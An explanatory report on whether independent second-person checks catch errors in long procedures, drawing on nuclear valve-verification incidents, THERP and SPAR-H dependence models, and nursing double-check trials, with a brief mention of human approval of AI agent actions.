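# Whether independent second-person checks catch errors in long safety-critical procedures

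## What is an independent check, and what would show that it works?

In an independent check, a second person works out whether a piece of work is right without first learning what the person who did it found. The second person is the checker, and the person or system that carries out the procedure is the performer. Nuclear plants ask for these checks on valve positions, and hospitals ask for them on doses of high-risk drugs. Airlines and software teams have their own forms of second-person checking, and people now approve actions proposed by AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own), either one at a time or in batches.

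In October 1983 operators at Indian Point Unit 2, a nuclear power plant in New York State, were preparing to restart the reactor after a shutdown. Earlier that month staff had closed two valves in the containment spray system, which sprays water inside the sealed reactor building during an accident. The restart checklist required one operator to make sure the valves were open again and a second to verify it. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Inadvertent Isolation of Containment Spray Systems* (1984), both operators had to confirm at the valves' electrical control centre that each valve was open and its breaker was off. But the control centre shows a valve's position only when the breaker is on. The first operator assumed that a colleague had already set the valves. The second took the locked-off breaker as a sign that they were open. The valves stayed closed until 29 November,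 when staff discovered the error during a routine pump test with the plant in normal operation. If an accident had happened in those five weeks, the spray would not have started automatically.

### Kinds of check

Industries use overlapping names for these arrangements. In *Check Mate*, a paper on human checking in high-hazard industries, Watson and Sides (2018) found little agreement about what the names mean. In hospitals, "double-checking" can mean anything from rereading one's own work to a separate review by a colleague. The first four definitions below follow the US Department of Energy's *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009), which the Department still lists as current.

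| Kind of check | Who checks, and when | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Self-check | The performer alone, thinking before an action and looking at the result after it | Prevent an error |
| Peer check | Two people together, before and during an action, agreeing that it is the right action on the right component | Prevent an error |
| Concurrent verification | Two people at the same time and place, each separately confirming the component's condition before, during and after the action | Prevent an error |
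| Independent verification | The checker alone, at a later time and away from the performer | Reveal an error |
| Primed check | The checker, after learning what the performer found or expects | Usually reveal an error |

Priming can occur in any check that involves two people. A nurse who hands a colleague a syringe and says "five milligrams, can you check?" has primed the check, whatever the hospital's policy calls it. Whether a check prevents or reveals an error also depends on when it happens. Checking a syringe before the injection can reveal an error in the preparation and prevent it from reaching the patient. Watson and Sides point out that a check that reveals an error only helps if the system leaves time to correct it before it does damage.

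The fullest account of how to arrange such checks is the Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993), written for the contractors who run its nuclear and other facilities. It calls a check independent if the checker has not been influenced by watching the job or taking part in it. Someone who watches an operator carry out a step will naturally assume that the operator got it right, though the operator may have misread the procedure or the label, or may be standing at the wrong valve. The Department therefore wants the checker to come later, walk through the procedure alone and examine each component. To check a hand-operated valve, the checker tries to turn the wheel in the closing direction. The wheel will not move if the valve is closed, but will move slightly if it is open, in which case the checker then turns it back. *Assessing Independent Verification*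 (1996), the Department's companion text for auditors, counts a check only if the checker identifies the component and determines both the position it should have and the position it does have. The second operator at Indian Point inferred the actual position without observing it.

Some work does not allow this separation. Operators often set a partly open valve by closing it and then counting turns, so a checker who repeated the procedure would undo the setting. Nobody can tell from a finished cover whether the bolts went on in the right order. A wrongly placed electrical jumper may shut down critical equipment before a later checker arrives. For such jobs, the Department of Energy recommends concurrent verification, in which the performer and checker each identify the component for themselves before they agree on the action. The checker loses some independence by watching the performer act,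 but can catch an error in time.

### Kinds of error

An omission is a failure to do a required step. A commission is an error in which the performer does a step wrongly or does the wrong step. Psychologists also sort errors by their origin. In a slip, the performer intends the right thing but acts wrongly. In a mistake, the performer does what he or she intended, but the intention was wrong. Omissions and commissions can each be slips or mistakes. For example, a nurse may leave out a dose because she forgot it, or because she wrongly believed that the doctor had stopped the drug.

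The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) collected other spray-system failures along with the one at Indian Point, and they differ in these same ways. At Turkey Point in Florida, an operator meant to close valves on Unit 3, which was shut down, but closed the identical valves on Unit 4, which then ran at power for about 50 hours with them closed. This was an error of commission and, judging by the NRC's description, a slip.

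In February 1984, two operators at San Onofre Unit 3 in California completed and verified the whole valve checklist, but a repair then required the plant to shut down again and close the spray valves. Plant rules allowed a supervisor to mark on the old checklist only the valves that operators should reposition and double-verify before the next restart. The supervisor who did this overlooked the spray valves. The operators double-verified the valves he had marked, and the spray valves stayed closed until 17 March, by which time the reactor was at roughly full power.

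The Farley Unit 2 case in Alabama comes closest to a mistake. The manufacturer had lengthened the valve stems, so six inches of thread stuck out even when a valve was closed. Operators had learned to judge a valve's position by its stem, so they took these valves to be open. The plant's owner concluded that the valves had been closed since before the reactor first started up, more than 17 months before anyone noticed. It is fairly safe to infer that a second operator with the same training would have looked at the same stem and agreed.

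### Detection rate and its substitutes

Suppose a procedure has 200 steps and the performer gets 10 of them wrong. The checker reports 9 steps as wrong, and 7 of those really are. The detection rate, the share of errors that the check catches, is 7 of 10, or 70%, and the miss rate is 30%. The other 2 reports are false alarms, in which the checker reports correct work as wrong. If the performer fixes all 7 errors the checker found, 3 residual errors remain after the check.

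False alarms matter because a checker who "corrects" work that was already right creates a new error. For this reason, the Department of Energy forbids checkers to change anything. A checker who finds a discrepancy stops and calls a supervisor, because the discrepancy may be the checker's own mistake.

Calculating the detection rate requires the total number of errors in the procedure, here 10, which ordinary records do not contain. The checker's paperwork shows 200 signed steps and 9 reports. The same paperwork could come from a procedure with 7 errors, all of which the checker caught, or from one with 70, of which the checker caught 7. An approval rate has the same defect. A checker who passes 190 steps and rejects 10 has approved 95% of them, but the 10 rejected steps may be the ten with errors or may all be correct. This holds whoever or whatever did the work, so it also applies to an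 approval step, where an AI agent waits for a person to permit its next action, its plan or its result.

Organisations nevertheless tend to count signatures, because those are the records they have. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, to which wrongly positioned feedwater valves contributed, American regulators required plants to have a second qualified person verify that safety equipment was back in service. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Independent Verification* (1984) calls for this to be recorded with the initials or signatures of both people. Such records can be unreliable. The same notice reports that staff at the Rancho Seco plant in California had been filling in the log for two safety components without making sure that the entries were accurate, and the plant ran with a diesel generator out of action for 29 hours and a high-pressure injection pump for 66.

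Hospital research has the same problem. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of why nurses do or do not carry out the checks their hospitals require. They warn that studies often measure adherence by whether someone documented a second check, which does not show whether the second nurse checked independently or thought about it at all. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, found that nurses in a children's hospital setting complied with the double-checking rule very often but rarely checked independently.

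Low compliance can also be a misleading guide to how many hazards people catch. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which hospital staff looked for planted hazards, the median participant carried out only one of seven items on the double-check list but still spotted or avoided six of eight hazards.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Trials with planted, or "seeded", errors come closest to measuring detection, because the experimenter knows how many errors there are. Organisations can also use seeded errors to test their own checkers. These trials give a separate detection rate for each type of error. In the opioid simulation, 63% of participants noticed an expired drug and 55% noticed a documented allergy. If the experimenter also assigns people at random to check alone or in pairs, differences in detection can be attributed to the check rather than to the type of ward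 or nurse that uses it. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) did this with nurses in a simulated patient-care scenario, in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check*. Pairs found more errors than single nurses but still missed many. A newer randomised simulation, *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026), found a benefit for experienced nurses but none for nurses early in their careers. The weakness of these trials is that simulations differ from real wards, since participants know they are being tested and eight hazards in one room is more than nurses would meet on most shifts.

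Direct observation gives up some of that control to study real work. An observer follows a nurse, notes how each dose is given and later compares the notes with the prescription. *Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients*, a systematic review, treats this as the standard method. In one large study, Westbrook and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. But comparing the finished dose with the prescription counts only the errors that remain after the check, which gives a residual error rate. To calculate a detection rate, the observer must also record what was wrong before the check. Doses are also not assigned to a second check at random, because hospitals require one for the drugs they consider dangerous. And people may work more carefully when observed, a problem that *Intravenous Medication Administration Errors in Hospitalised Patients* raises about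 this whole body of research.

Incident reports are much weaker evidence. Somebody has to notice an error before anyone can report it, so the errors that both people missed are the most likely to be absent. *Medication-related adverse events in health care*, an overview of the field, says that direct surveillance and computerised methods find up to eight times as many events as voluntary reporting. A better check might even increase the number of reports, because the checker now notices errors that used to be missed.

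*Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital in Victoria, Australia, that tried to compare single with double checking in this way. Staff reported four administration errors in seven months of single checking and five in the same months of the previous year, when two people had checked. The difference was not significant, but with so few errors, only a very large difference could have been. If the number of doses was the same in both periods, the counts are compatible with single checking producing anywhere from about a sixth as many reported errors as double checking to nearly four times as many.

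Incident investigations can explain how a particular check failed. Without the Commission's account of Indian Point, nobody outside the plant would know about the dark position indicator. But investigations cannot show how often checks fail, because nobody writes a report about the hundreds of valves that two operators checked correctly.

Expert estimates are the weakest evidence on whether checks work. Safety analysts in high-hazard industries have to put a figure on how reliable a check is, and they rely on judgement where no measurements exist. Their estimates may be the best available basis for a design decision, but they cannot test whether checks work because they already include the expert's opinion on that question.

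### The claim to be tested

The Department of Energy makes the case for a second person in a guide that it reaffirmed in 2001 and has since archived. It reasons that even a good operator can make a mistake, but two operators are unlikely to make the same mistake independently, so a second check adds safety. The Department also predicts that a checker who walks through the procedure alone will probably detect the operator's errors. It bases this prediction on industry experience and gives no detection rate.

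This argument depends mostly on the two people failing independently. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that both miss an error is the product of their individual chances of missing it, so few errors will get past both. Whether their failures are unrelated is an empirical question, and the more one person's failure raises the likelihood of the other's, the less protection the second check adds. Separating the two people in time and place removes one source of dependence, the influence of watching each other. It would not have helped with the long valve stems at Farley, which would have misled anyone who relied on them. The Department's guide partly addresses that problem by rejecting stem height as a reliable indicator and calling for more than one method of verification where possible.

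The claim is also slightly too narrow, because an error can go uncorrected even when the performer and checker make different mistakes. At Indian Point, one operator trusted a colleague and the other trusted a breaker, and those two different mistakes left the valves closed. The relevant measure is how often a checker misses an existing error, for whatever reason.

The plant records don't show how often that is. In 1984 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission observed that personnel errors had continued at an excessive rate since 1982, after the new verification rules. It blamed poor application of the rules. Inspectors had found vague definitions, unclear procedures and managers who attached too little importance to the checks, and the Commission believed that proper verification could have prevented many of the events. That may well be right, but a list of failures would also fit a check that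 catches less than its designers expected even when people do it properly. More than thirty years later, Watson and Sides still found no evidence on how effective the nuclear industry's kinds of check are. Hospitals had more studies, but few good ones. Pfeiffer (2020), commenting on a systematic review of double-checking for medicines, counted three good-quality studies among its thirteen, and one of the three gave evidence that a second check reduces errors.

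## How much protection should a second person add?

How much protection a second person should add depends first on the length of the procedure. Suppose a procedure has 200 steps and the performer has a 0.3% chance of getting each one wrong. The chance of getting all 200 right is 0.997²⁰⁰, or about 55%, so about 45% of runs contain at least one error. A checker who catches 70% of errors lowers the chance of an uncaught error on each step to 0.09%, but about 16.5% of runs would still end with at least one. If the checker catches 95%, about 3% of runs would end with an uncaught error.

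| Steps | Runs with an error, no check | Runs with a residual error, 70% detection | Runs with a residual error, 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.9% | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| 200 | 45.2% | 16.5% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 95.0% | 59.4% | 13.9% |

A checked procedure carries about the same risk as an unchecked one whose length equals the number of checked steps multiplied by the checker's miss rate. For example, 1,000 checked steps with a 5% miss rate are about as risky as 50 unchecked steps. To keep the chance of a residual error below 1%, a checker would have to catch about 98.3% of errors in a 200-step procedure and 99.7% in a 1,000-step procedure.

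The calculation assumes that every step is equally error-prone and that errors on different steps are independent. It also assumes that the checker examines every step, catches every kind of error equally often and introduces no new errors through false alarms. In practice, errors often cluster. An operator who misreads a heading may get the next ten steps wrong, and the checker may then miss all ten for a single reason. If the average number of errors stays the same, clustering means that fewer runs go wrong, but each bad run contains more errors.

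### Dependence between performer and checker

A measured detection rate already includes any effect of the performer's failure on the checker. Where nobody has measured the rate, safety analysts have to estimate it, and the nuclear industry's standard tool for this is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Swain and Rook developed THERP at Sandia National Laboratories. The *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) described it in full in a draft for comment, and the final edition followed in 1983.

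An analyst using THERP breaks a job into small tasks, estimates the chance of error on each and draws a tree in which every task branches into success and failure. Multiplying the estimates along a path gives the chance of that sequence, but only if each estimate is adjusted for what happened earlier on the path. Swain and Guttmann illustrate this with two neighbouring valves, either of which is enough to make a system work. An operator has a 1 in 100 chance of forgetting to open each valve. If the two errors are unrelated, the chance of forgetting both is 1 in 10,000. But if an operator who forgets one always forgets the other, the chance is 1 in 100.

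The same reasoning applies when one person performs a task and another checks it. If the two were equally error-prone and completely independent, the chance that both fail would be the square of the chance that one does. Swain and Guttmann call that situation "most unusual". They also think it unlikely that a checker would miss every error the performer makes. The degree of dependence usually lies between these extremes, and THERP reduces the whole range to five levels. In the formulas below, N is the chance that the checker would miss an error if the performer's failure had no influence on the check. The last two columns apply the formulas to a checker with an N of 5% and to the 200-step procedure above.

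| Dependence | Checker's miss rate | Miss rate when N is 5% | Runs with a residual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 9.8% | 5.7% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 18.6% | 10.5% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 52.5% | 27.0% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 45.2% |

Each intermediate formula is a weighted average of two extremes, one in which the checker is fully independent and one in which the checker is certain to repeat the performer's failure. The extremes are weighted equally for high dependence, 6 to 1 in favor of independence for moderate dependence, and 19 to 1 in favor of independence for low dependence.

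Dependence between the two people sets a minimum miss rate. Even if N were zero, the checker would miss 5% of errors at low dependence, about 14% at moderate and 50% at high. At high dependence, choosing a more skilled checker therefore helps little. Halving N from 5% to 2.5% lowers the miss rate only from 52.5% to 51.3%.

Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, work through a more realistic case. A reactor is losing coolant through a small leak, and two senior control-room staff are following the emergency procedure. One operates the panels while the other talks a junior colleague through valve changes elsewhere in the plant by telephone. Bell and Swain choose high dependence because they judge that the second will mostly trust the first to get things right, but will still catch about half of his errors.

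The calculation for a single omitted step starts with a 1% chance of error and doubles it to 2% because of the stress of the emergency. The formula gives the second person a 51% chance of missing the omission, so the chance that the step is omitted and not caught is 1.02%. If the two people were independent, it would be 0.04%.

Nine such errors counted towards failure of the whole response. With high dependence, the chance that at least one of them gets through is 8.2%. The same error rates can be put through the other formulas:

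| Assumption about the second person | Chance of at least one uncorrected error |
|---|---|
| No second person | 15.3% |
| High dependence | 8.2% |
| Moderate dependence | 2.7% |
| Low dependence | 1.3% |
| Zero dependence | 0.5% |

Depending on the level the analyst picks, the second person either roughly halves the risk or cuts it by a factor of about thirty.

Analysts must use judgement to choose between the intermediate levels, since Swain and Guttmann say there are no set rules. Bell and Swain advise choosing low if the situation seems much closer to independence, high if it seems very close to complete dependence, and moderate if the analyst cannot say either. Kelly and Boring's 2009 course for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, assumes moderate dependence between a supervisor who reads out an emergency procedure and an operator who carries it out.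 That is a reasonable choice, but another analyst could defend low or high.

### Where the numbers come from

The handbooks' worked examples also put figures on particular checks:

| Check | Chance that it fails to correct the error |
|---|---|
| Inspection of a valve switch after a monthly flush, including the chance that nobody inspects it | 10% |
| Scheduled monthly check of a coolant valve | 5% |
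| Second person in the control room, busy on the telephone during an emergency | About 50% |

The first figure comes from the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), a 1975 risk assessment of American nuclear plants. According to Swain and Guttmann, the analysts assumed a 0.3% chance of omitting an item in the middle of a written procedure, the same error rate as in the 200-step example, and multiplied it by a 10% chance that the inspection would fail. The 10% already included an allowance for dependence. Swain and Guttmann call this a gross estimate that was adequate for its purpose. They use the 5% figure to show how to do a calculation, and the 50% is Bell and Swain's judgement of one scene, so none of the three is a measured miss rate.

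Swain and Guttmann say openly that they drew on laboratory studies, incident records, interviews and their own experience as psychologists, and used judgement where they had no documented data. They make no apology for the amount of judgement in the handbook, and write that "we hope that others will verify our speculations". Bell and Swain add that most of the error rates were extrapolated from similar tasks outside nuclear plants. The uncertainty ranges around those rates are also subjective.

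According to the handbook, many of its estimates could be three times too high or too low. If that applies to the 0.3% error rate in the 200-step procedure, between 18% and 84% of unchecked runs could contain an error. With a checker who catches 95% of errors, between 1% and nearly 9% of runs could still contain one. These ranges do not include the uncertainty about dependence.

The dependence formulas are no better supported. Swain and Guttmann introduced them to replace a method that Swain's team had used in the Reactor Safety Study. For moderate dependence, the earlier method took the geometric mean of the checker's miss rates at zero dependence (N) and complete dependence (1), which is the square root of N. When N is 1%, the old formula gives 10% and the new one 15%, a small difference by the standards of this field. But when N is 0.01%, the old formula gives 1% and the new one still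 gives 14%, because only the new formula has a floor. The handbook's reasons for the change are that the new formulas are easier to understand, more flexible and somewhat more cautious. Those are sensible reasons for an engineering rule, but they are not evidence that real checkers' miss rates have such a floor.

The formulas also cover only cases where one failure makes another more likely, although a person who has just made an error, or who is competing with a colleague, may take extra care. Swain and Guttmann consider such cases rare in nuclear plants. For three people in a row, the formulas treat the third person's chance of failure as depending only on whether the second failed, a simplification that Swain and Guttmann admit is not entirely valid.

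The handbook is more reliable on timing, because that part is mostly arithmetic. In one of its examples, an operator tests an emergency coolant system every 90 days. There is a 1% chance that he leaves the main valve in the wrong position, and a 10% chance that nobody corrects this at the time. Without further checks, the valve then stays wrong until the next test, 2,160 hours later. Swain and Guttmann add two monthly checks, each with a 5% chance of missing the error, and calculate that the valve would stay wrong for an average of 797 hours. (Weighting the three possible discovery times by their probabilities gives 758.) Perfect monthly checks would only reduce the average to 720 hours, because the first one comes a month after the error. For a check of this kind, checking sooner helps more than checking more accurately. If the only check before the next test came a day after the error and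 missed 20% of errors, the average would be about 450 hours.

### Errors that are hard for everyone

In THERP, two tasks can be dependent because failure on one directly affects the other, or because a common influence such as stress affects both. How hard an error is to see can also be a common influence, so two people can miss the same errors even with no contact between them.

Some safety-critical systems run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, in the hope that the versions will not all fail on the same input. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that even if the teams work in complete isolation, their programs will fail together more often than they would if their failures were statistically independent, as long as some inputs are harder to handle than others. Applying this result to human checkers is an inference, but the only premise that needs testing is that some errors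 are harder to catch than others.

Let q be the chance that a checker misses a particular error. Two equally able checkers who never communicate both miss that error with a chance of q². Across all errors, the share that both miss is the average of q², written E[q²]. By the definition of variance,

E[q²] = E[q]² + Var(q)

The first term on the right is the square of the average miss rate, which is the result if the two checks are treated as independent. The second term measures how much the miss rate varies from error to error. Because this term cannot be negative, assuming independence underestimates how often both checks miss an error, unless every error is equally hard to catch.

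Suppose there are 1,000 errors, half easy and half hard, and each checker misses 5% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. The first checker misses 25 easy errors and 300 hard ones. Of those, the second misses about one easy error and 180 hard ones, so both miss 18.1% of the 1,000 errors. Squaring the average miss rate of 32.5% would give only 10.6%.

The second checker is as good as the first, but she misses 56% of the errors that reach her because the first has already removed most of the easy ones. With a single-checker miss rate (N) of 32.5%, THERP's formulas give 42% for moderate dependence and 66% for high dependence. Her 56% falls between them, so two people who have never met can look as dependent as two colleagues in the same control room. A third, fourth or fifth checker of the same kind would miss about 60% of the errors left by the one before.

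Variation in difficulty has a large effect only if miss rates differ a lot between errors. In the opioid simulation, the detection rates for the expired drug and the documented allergy were only eight percentage points apart. If the rates for all errors fell within a range that narrow, variation in difficulty would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the share of errors that both checkers miss.

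Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the result to teams that use different methods. If the first check has a miss rate of q₁ for a given error and the second has q₂, the share that both miss is

E[q₁q₂] = E[q₁]E[q₂] + Cov(q₁, q₂)

The last term, the covariance, is positive when the same errors are hard for both methods and negative when the errors that are hard for one are easy for the other. When it is negative, the pair misses fewer errors than independence predicts. Suppose the second check in the example used a method that missed 60% of the easy errors and only 5% of the hard ones. Its average miss rate would still be 32.5%, but the two checks together would miss 3% of the errors instead of 18.1%. This is a strong reason to make the second check different from the first, and it fits the Department of Energy's advice to use more than one method for valves.

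The same equation applies to a performer and a checker. Steps that are confusing to perform may also be confusing to check. Suppose half of the 200 steps have an error chance of 0.1% and a miss rate of 5%, and the other half have an error chance of 0.5% and a miss rate of 60%. The average error chance is still 0.3% and the average miss rate still 32.5%. Multiplying the averages gives a residual error in 17.7% of runs, but the true figure is 26.3%.

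A test with seeded errors therefore gives the right detection rate for real work only if the seeded errors resemble the ones people make. If a manager planted errors evenly across those 200 steps, the checker would catch 67.5% of them, but only 49% of the performer's own errors, because most of those fall on the steps that are hard to check.

### Mindset and later methods

In 2005 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis), a simpler successor to THERP. It keeps the five levels of dependence but attributes dependence to mindset. People form a picture of what is happening and fit new information into it, so if the picture is wrong, their later actions will be wrong too until something makes them question it.

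Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, conclude from this that a second failure is no more likely than usual after a slip, because the person still understands the situation correctly. After a mistake, the misunderstanding persists and makes further errors more likely. They are writing mainly about successive actions by the same crew. If this carries over to a performer and a checker, a second person should protect well against slips, such as closing the valves on the wrong unit at Turkey Point, but poorly against a misunderstanding that both people share.

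In their view, only new information reliably breaks a mindset. It can come from an alarm, a colleague with a different perspective or evidence that the current approach isn't working, but it must be strong enough to change how people understand the situation. A different crew or a long delay may help, but neither guarantees independence, because a whole organisation can share the same belief, such as the operators' trust in the long valve stems at Farley.

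Whaley and Kelly illustrate this with an incident at a plant that was shut down for maintenance. A relief valve stuck open, and the reactor lost about 2,000 gallons of coolant before operators isolated the leak, which they did within 17 minutes. The Commission's analysts had to estimate what would have happened if the operators had failed to recognise the leak. Whaley and Kelly argue that the same misunderstanding would not also have stopped the operators from pumping water back in, because the falling water level would eventually have made the cooling pumps malfunction and set off alarms. They therefore put the dependence between the two failures at zero.

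SPAR-H also requires the analyst to assume at least moderate dependence if a checker's failure would be the third error in a sequence, and at least high dependence if it would be the fourth, unless there is a compelling reason to assume less. Whaley and Kelly found analysts applying this rule to any third or fourth error, whether or not a checker was involved. They restrict the rule to cases where the checker is looking over the operator's shoulder and the relationship between them matters. They say dependence is likely if the two know and trust each other and the checker doesn't use a form.

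Whaley and Kelly also criticise the habit of assuming dependence everywhere. In THERP, the analyst assumes dependence between small tasks, such as pressing one button and then the next, unless they can justify independence. SPAR-H covers much larger events, each made up of many such tasks, and for these Whaley and Kelly want the analyst to justify dependence instead. Their argument gives no reason to assume that a checker is independent, because verifying a valve that a colleague has just set is a small task closely tied to the one before it, the kind THERP's assumption was made for.

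They also warn against counting the same influence twice. An analyst who has already raised the error rates of two actions because both take place under stress should not also add dependence for that stress. The same holds for difficulty. In the example of easy and hard errors, each checker misses a hard error 60% of the time, whatever the other does, so the two are independent once the error is known to be hard. The dependence appears only when the analyst averages the two kinds of error together. Analysts who know the miss rate for each kind can therefore do the calculation separately for each, and need a dependence formula only for any remaining influence between the two people.

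Whaley and Kelly describe much of their guidance as new and not yet evaluated for use in risk models. They base it on general research into memory and decision-making, and have no measurements of how often checkers share a performer's mindset. They offer no new method for choosing between low, moderate and high dependence, and tell analysts to depart from the SPAR-H table if they can justify it.

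The Commission has since developed another family of methods, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System, or IDHEAS. In its guidance on dependence, Tetter, Gunter and Presley (2021) define dependency as the effect that success or failure in one action has on the performance of later ones. Researchers can measure this effect directly for a performer and a checker by running trials with seeded errors and recording what each person misses. If the checker catches far fewer errors than her own detection rate predicts, the shortfall measures the dependence, whatever its cause. The lack of any benefit for early-career nurses in the 2026 simulation might reflect such a shortfall.

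## Does a second nurse catch more medication errors than one?

In simulations, pairs of nurses have caught more planted medication errors than single nurses, but how many more has varied widely. On real wards, where nurses rarely check independently, the evidence that a second nurse helps is weaker and harder to interpret.

### The 2026 trial

The fullest test is a randomised simulation from March 2026, in which 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs across 41 two-hour sessions. Every pair gave some sets of medicines with single checks and others with independent double-checks, in which each nurse separately confirmed the drug, the dose and the other essential details of the prescription. The researchers planted errors in the sets and randomised both the order of the two arrangements and the sets used for each. Because the same nurses worked under both arrangements, a difference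 in results cannot be explained by one arrangement having better nurses.

Nurses had 640 opportunities to detect an error across 1,160 doses. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors (95% confidence interval 60.9% to 71.4%), and pairs checking independently caught 77.7% (72.9% to 81.9%). For every 100 errors, double-checking caught about 11 more than single-checking but still missed about 22. Double-checking also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

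In relative terms, 77.7% is 17% higher than 66.3%. The researchers' adjusted estimate of the gain is 11% (confidence interval 1% to 21%), so the true benefit could be very small.

The whole gain came from experienced nurses. The fourth column below shows what two nurses would catch if each did as well as a nurse alone and their misses were unrelated. The last column is the pairs' miss rate divided by the single nurses' miss rate.

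| Nurses | Single check | Independent double-check | Predicted for two independent nurses | Ratio of miss rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% | 0.66 |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% | 1.22 |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% | 0.48 |

Early-career nurses caught six percentage points fewer errors with a second nurse than alone, but there was no real difference after adjustment. For experienced nurses, the adjusted gain from a second nurse was 26%. They also had more room to improve, because they missed 37% of the errors when working alone, compared with 27% for early-career nurses.

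Early-career nurses seem to have checked less thoroughly when they knew that someone would check after them. They detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. If that ratio applies to the raw figures in the table, they caught about 58% of errors as first checkers, and the second nurse brought the total to 67%, still below the 73% they caught alone. The researchers attribute this to social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when a task is shared. But the trial measured detection rather than effort, so a junior nurse might also have noticed something odd and said nothing, expecting a colleague to settle it.

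### How dependent were the two nurses?

The trial allows a rough comparison with the dependence levels in THERP, the nuclear industry's method for estimating human error. If the first nurse in a pair does as well as a nurse alone, the pair's miss rate divided by the single nurse's miss rate is the chance that the second nurse misses an error the first has missed. For all nurses this is 0.66, and THERP's formula for high dependence gives 0.67.

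That agreement is partly a coincidence. Chance variation in the two detection rates could put the ratio anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.85. The figure also pools two groups with very different results. Experienced nurses had a ratio of 0.48, close to the 0.46 that THERP gives for moderate dependence. Early-career nurses had a ratio of 1.22, which is higher than any level of dependence can produce, because a pair would miss no more errors than the first nurse alone even if the second nurse caught nothing.

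First checkers also did worse than nurses working alone. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026), an opinion article by one of the trial's authors, reports that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs. This presumably refers to what each nurse caught as a first checker, since the pairs together caught more. If first checkers caught about 60% of errors, the second nurses missed 55% of the rest, which is about halfway between the rates expected under moderate and high dependence.

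A 10% drop in a nurse's detection rate explains only a small part of the gap between 88.6% and 77.7%. If the first nurse caught 60% of errors and an independent second nurse caught the usual 66.3%, the pair would catch about 86%. If both caught 60%, the pair would catch 84%. So either the two nurses tended to miss the same errors, or the second nurse's detection rate fell by about a third.

Differences in how hard the errors are to catch could also explain the result alone. If each nurse missed 1% of one half of the planted errors and 67% of the other half, one nurse would miss about 34% overall, and two nurses who didn't influence each other would both miss about 22%, as in the trial. Comparing the pairs' results error by error would show how much of the dependence comes from difficulty.

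These calculations describe the dependence between two checkers, because both nurses were looking for errors that someone else had planted. A nurse who checks a dose that a colleague prepared may depend on that colleague more or less than the two checkers depended on each other.

### Earlier simulations

Some medication errors are far harder to catch than others, as Douglass and colleagues showed in a trial of 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses. The nurses treated a simulated adult patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One error was a wrong vial, which a nurse could find by reading the label. The other was a wrong dose for the patient's weight, which was more complex to detect. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American organisation that advises hospitals on medication errors, lists the results by type of error in its 2019 article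 *Independent Double Checks*.

A smaller simulation at a British children's hospital tested 21 nurses, each working both alone and with a colleague. The investigators built problems into the cases, such as prescribing errors and drugs the patient should not be given. Nurses working alone detected 49 of 76 problems, and pairs detected 37 of 42.

| Simulation and planted error | One nurse | Two nurses | Predicted for two independent nurses |
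|---|---|---|---|
| Adult sepsis, wrong vial | 54% | 100% | 79% |
| Adult sepsis, wrong dose for weight | 9% | 33% | 17% |
| British children's hospital, several problems | 64% | 88% | 87% |
| 2026 trial, several errors | 66% | 78% | 89% |

In the sepsis scenario, pairs did better than independence predicts on both errors, though the numbers are small. Seven of 21 pairs caught the dosing error, compared with 2 of 22 in the single-check group. If the second nurse had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The result for the wrong vial is much harder to attribute to chance. The formula for independent checkers leaves out two effects that might explain why pairs did better than predicted. Nurses may look more carefully when explicitly asked to double-check, or one nurse's question may prompt the other to look again.

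Conversation between the nurses did not always help. In some double-checking pairs, the second nurse rushed or wrongly reassured a colleague who had raised a concern. Four of the 22 pairs assigned to single checks chose to double-check, which would tend to reduce the measured benefit.

The British result is almost exactly what two independent checks would produce, but with only 42 problems, the pairs' true detection rate could be anywhere from about 75% to 95%, a range that includes the 2026 trial's 78%. The nurses in the British simulation also made five errors of their own in preparing or giving medicines, four when working alone and one in pairs. This difference means little, because single nurses had nearly twice as many problems to deal with and so probably had more chances to go wrong. Double-checking took about as long as single-checking in the simulation, whereas it took five minutes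 longer in the 2026 trial.

Simulations therefore give good reason to think that a second nurse can help, though their results differ on how much. In the most striking failure in the table, pairs of nurses missed the dosing error less often than single nurses did, but two-thirds of the pairs still missed it.

### Checks on real wards

Real double-checks look very different from the simulated ones. The Sydney children's hospital that Westbrook and colleagues observed in 2016 required two nurses to check most medicines independently, and its policy detailed the steps. The observers classed a whole check as primed if priming occurred at any step, and as incomplete if the nurses skipped one.

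| What nurses did when policy required a double-check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose compared the observers' notes with the patients' records. Errors occurred in 72% of doses with a complete double-check and 71% of the other doses. These rates are high partly because any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy counted as an error, except wrong timing.

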